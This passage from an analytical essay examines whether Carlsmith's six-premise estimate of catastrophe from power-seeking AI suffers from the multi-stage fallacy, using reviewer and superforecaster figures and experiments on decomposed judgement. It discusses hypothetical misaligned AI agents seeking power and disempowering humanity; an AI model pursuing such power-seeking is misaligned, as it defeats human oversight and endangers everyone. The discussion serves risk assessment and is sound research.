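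Anonymous 1's answers fit this pattern better than they fit the careless-world example, since that reviewer gives Alignment Difficulty 80% but the fourth premise 10%. The pattern is less likely in worlds where people don't know they have a problem, and Carlsmith words the third premise to include those worlds. His main worry is about systems that look safe, so the careless-world example is probably closer to what he had in mind. How far to adjust the estimates, and in which direction, depends on how visible one expects the danger to be.

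### The superforecasters' two totals

The superforecaster panel gave the sixth premise, Catastrophe, a median of 40%. Its medians for all six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but its median for the overall probability was 1%. A gap of this kind can arise even if every forecaster multiplies correctly, so it is not necessarily evidence of the multi-stage fallacy.

Suppose three people judge an argument with two steps. Ana gives the steps 80% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 80%, and Chloe gives them 20% and 20%. Multiplying each person's two figures gives 8%, 8% and 4%, so the median overall estimate is 8%. But the median for each step is 20%, and 20% of 20% is 4%. Although nobody made a mistake, multiplying the medians gives half the median overall estimate.

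The effect can go the other way. If Chloe says 50% for each step, her total is 25% and the median total is still 8%, but the medians now multiply to 25%. So we can't tell from the panel's 0.2% whether its members fell for the fallacy. The effect also doesn't apply to the panel's 25% for the fourth premise, which is the median answer to one question.

In an extra question, Good Judgment asked each forecaster whether multiplying the premises gave a significantly different result from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly, and if so, in which direction. The comparison has to be made for one person at a time, because a group's medians mix people with different reasons for doubt.

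The panel also answered a question with far fewer steps. Assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, it gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. It gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the two medians multiply to 2.4%. That is about half of Carlsmith's 5% for 2070, even though the question allows 130 more years and doesn't require his six premises. The panel's members may have tried to keep their answers consistent, and the 2.4% is also a product of medians. Still, it suggests that most of their optimism would have remained if they had been asked about fewer steps.

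### What experiments say about breaking questions up

A forecaster whose direct estimate is higher than the product of the probabilities for each step has to decide which to correct. Researchers who study judgement generally recommend breaking hard questions into parts. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) note in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* that Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who wrote the best-known book on superforecasters, consider this habit a key to those forecasters' success.

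But the method Gomez and colleagues describe differs from Carlsmith's chain. A forecaster divides the future into cases that cover every possibility, estimates the chance of the event in each, and adds up the results. Applied to the third premise, with the first two assumed, the calculation would be

P(damage) = P(hard) × P(damage | hard) + P(not hard) × P(damage | not hard),

where "hard" means that the third premise is true, and "damage" means a trillion dollars of harm from misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith's chain contains only the part before the plus sign, which is 26% on his numbers. If such damage had a 10% chance even when alignment wasn't hard, the total would be 32%. That is a good reason to raise an estimate of AI disasters in general, but the fourth premise would stay at 65%.

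Gomez and colleagues also tested how well people's estimates of the parts fit their estimates of the whole. In April 2019, they asked 96 people three questions about the next thirty days, including whether Theresa May would call an election. Participants first estimated each probability directly. They then estimated how likely success would have to be for her to call an election, and how likely success actually was. Finally, they answered the original question again.

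About 30% of the direct answers conflicted with the participant's answers about the parts. For example, a participant might think May's chance of success was high enough for her to act, but still give less than even odds that she would. Nearly 64% of the participants gave a conflicting answer at least once. Thinking about the parts didn't help much. On revision, only 12.8% of the inconsistent judgements became consistent, and 3.5% of the consistent ones became inconsistent.

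These were short-term questions about particular people's decisions, so the percentages don't apply to AI in 2070. But the experiment shows that direct estimates often differ from estimates built from parts, even in simple cases. The difference alone doesn't show which estimate is better.

Direct estimates can also be wrong because of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things happening together to be more likely than one of them happening at all, which is impossible. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) discusses an experiment in which 83 people judged the chances of everyday weather events, such as rain and wind, separately and in combination. They often made this mistake, even though weather is familiar to everyone. A detailed story about an AI takeover could seem too likely for the same reason, and splitting it into steps would then correct the estimate. One forecaster who commented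 on Carlsmith's draft similarly said that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, so checking each step usually lowers the estimate for good reason.

Breaking a question up can also raise estimates. People often give an event a higher probability when they see a list of particular ways it could happen. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) summarises findings that this effect reverses when the list consists of one unlikely example and a catch-all for the rest. People also give an event a lower probability when the alternative is divided into several possibilities than when it is described simply as the event not happening.

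A forecaster who reads a list of ways AI could do a trillion dollars of damage, such as Garfinkel's examples of a crash, a pandemic and wrecked infrastructure, may therefore give the fourth premise a higher probability than one who reads only the premise. Carlsmith's explanation lists three reasons the premise might be false, which could lower a reader's estimate. These effects depend on which side of the question has the longer list, and they could change the estimates even if nobody multiplied the premises' probabilities.

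Forecasters can also use smaller questions without multiplying the answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure for AI forecasters in which one agent writes up to five smaller questions and others answer them without knowing the main question. The final forecast uses those answers as extra evidence. Someone estimating the fourth premise could get separate forecasts for how many firms will build APS systems and how regulators will respond to early accidents, and then judge the premise as a whole. People answering the smaller questions couldn't adjust their answers to reach an overall estimate they already had in mind, but the final forecaster would still have to decide how to combine the answers.

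### The argument since 2025

In 2025, Yudkowsky repeated the charge in a comment on an essay about the epistemic advantages of working as a moderate. He called Carlsmith's 5% a "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate" and mocked it for including only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another commenter replied that this misstated the second premise, which concerns strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower category than agentic AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter still agreed that Carlsmith's report suffers from the fallacy, because an AI takeover could easily happen without strong incentives to build APS systems in particular.

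One participant in the discussion thought it unfair to call an error blindingly obvious after the event, since it had not been obvious to careful people at the time. Another answered that people can still look back at a bad argument and learn to recognise the pattern.

Most of this concerned the early premises, where Carlsmith's estimates now look too low because AI companies have spent heavily on agents since 2021. Raising those estimates still leaves his total below 10%. Raising the second from 80% to 95% takes the product from 5.1% to 6.1%, and raising the first to 95% as well takes it to 8.9%. The fourth premise's 65% wouldn't change, because it is conditional on the first two being true. Anyone who thinks the total should be 50% or more therefore has to argue for much higher numbers on the later premises too.

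In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith reduced the problem to two claims: superintelligent AI agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity, and they might be motivated to do so. He asked his audience to judge the second claim on the assumption that the first is true, even if they thought the first was silly. The fourth premise requires the same mental effort.

The new version has no trillion-dollar stage, so it avoids the uncertainty about where damage ends and disempowerment begins. Both of its claims are only about what might happen, so it doesn't provide a new estimate. Carlsmith also divides the first claim into whether people will build such agents and whether those agents will be in a position to take over, which makes three claims. Two claims at even odds would give 25%, and three would give 12.5%, so a forecaster using the newer version could also end up with too low an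 estimate.

### How much of the spread the charge explains

If multiplying premises had lowered everyone's estimates equally, correcting for it would leave the reviewers about as far apart as before. Suppose all the odds given for the fourth premise were a third of what they should have been. After correction, Anonymous 1's 10% would become 25%, Carlsmith's 65% would become 85%, and Wallace's 95% would become 98%, but the ratio between the highest and lowest odds would stay the same. The bias could explain the spread only if it had affected the reviewers who gave low estimates far more than those who gave high ones.

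A reluctance to give extreme probabilities can't explain the reviewers' disagreement, because it brings high and low answers closer together. A reviewer who privately believes 98% might write 90%, and one who believes 2% might write 10%.

Failing to assume the earlier premises could lower some reviewers' answers more than others', but only by a limited amount. Suppose Anonymous 1 ignored the third premise when answering 10% for the fourth. The chance that both premises are true can't exceed the chance that the fourth is true, so it is at most 10%. Anonymous 1 gives the third premise 80%, so the correct answer for the fourth, given the third, would be at most 10/80, or 12.5%. Even if Anonymous 1 had ignored all three earlier premises, to which the reviewer's answers give a combined probability of 36%, the correct answer would be at most 10/36, or 28%.

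The same calculation puts the superforecaster panel's estimate at no more than about 43% if the panel ignored only the third premise, and 60% if it ignored all three. The estimate would reach those limits only if large failures never happen when an ignored premise is false. The limits are rough because the panel's figures are medians, but even the higher one is below Carlsmith's 65%.

The charge is stronger against reviewers with mid-range estimates. Tarsney gave the third premise 50% and the fourth 40%, so if Tarsney made the same mistake, the corrected figure for the fourth could be as high as 80%. Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner both gave the third premise 40% and the fourth 65%, so their corrected figures could be as high as 100%. If they adjusted as little as the forecaster in the careless-world example, a correction of about twenty points would put their estimates among the high ones.

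Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who all worry that multiplying premises makes estimates too low, gave the fourth premise 90% or more. This worry may have led them to give higher numbers. They may also have taken the worry seriously because they already thought disaster likely and Carlsmith's total looked wrong to them.

The multi-stage fallacy could therefore explain much of the gap between 65% and the answers of 80% or more, but very little of the gap between 10% and 65%. Anonymous 1's answer would not come near Carlsmith's unless they changed their mind about how people respond to early failures or about how many actors can build APS systems.
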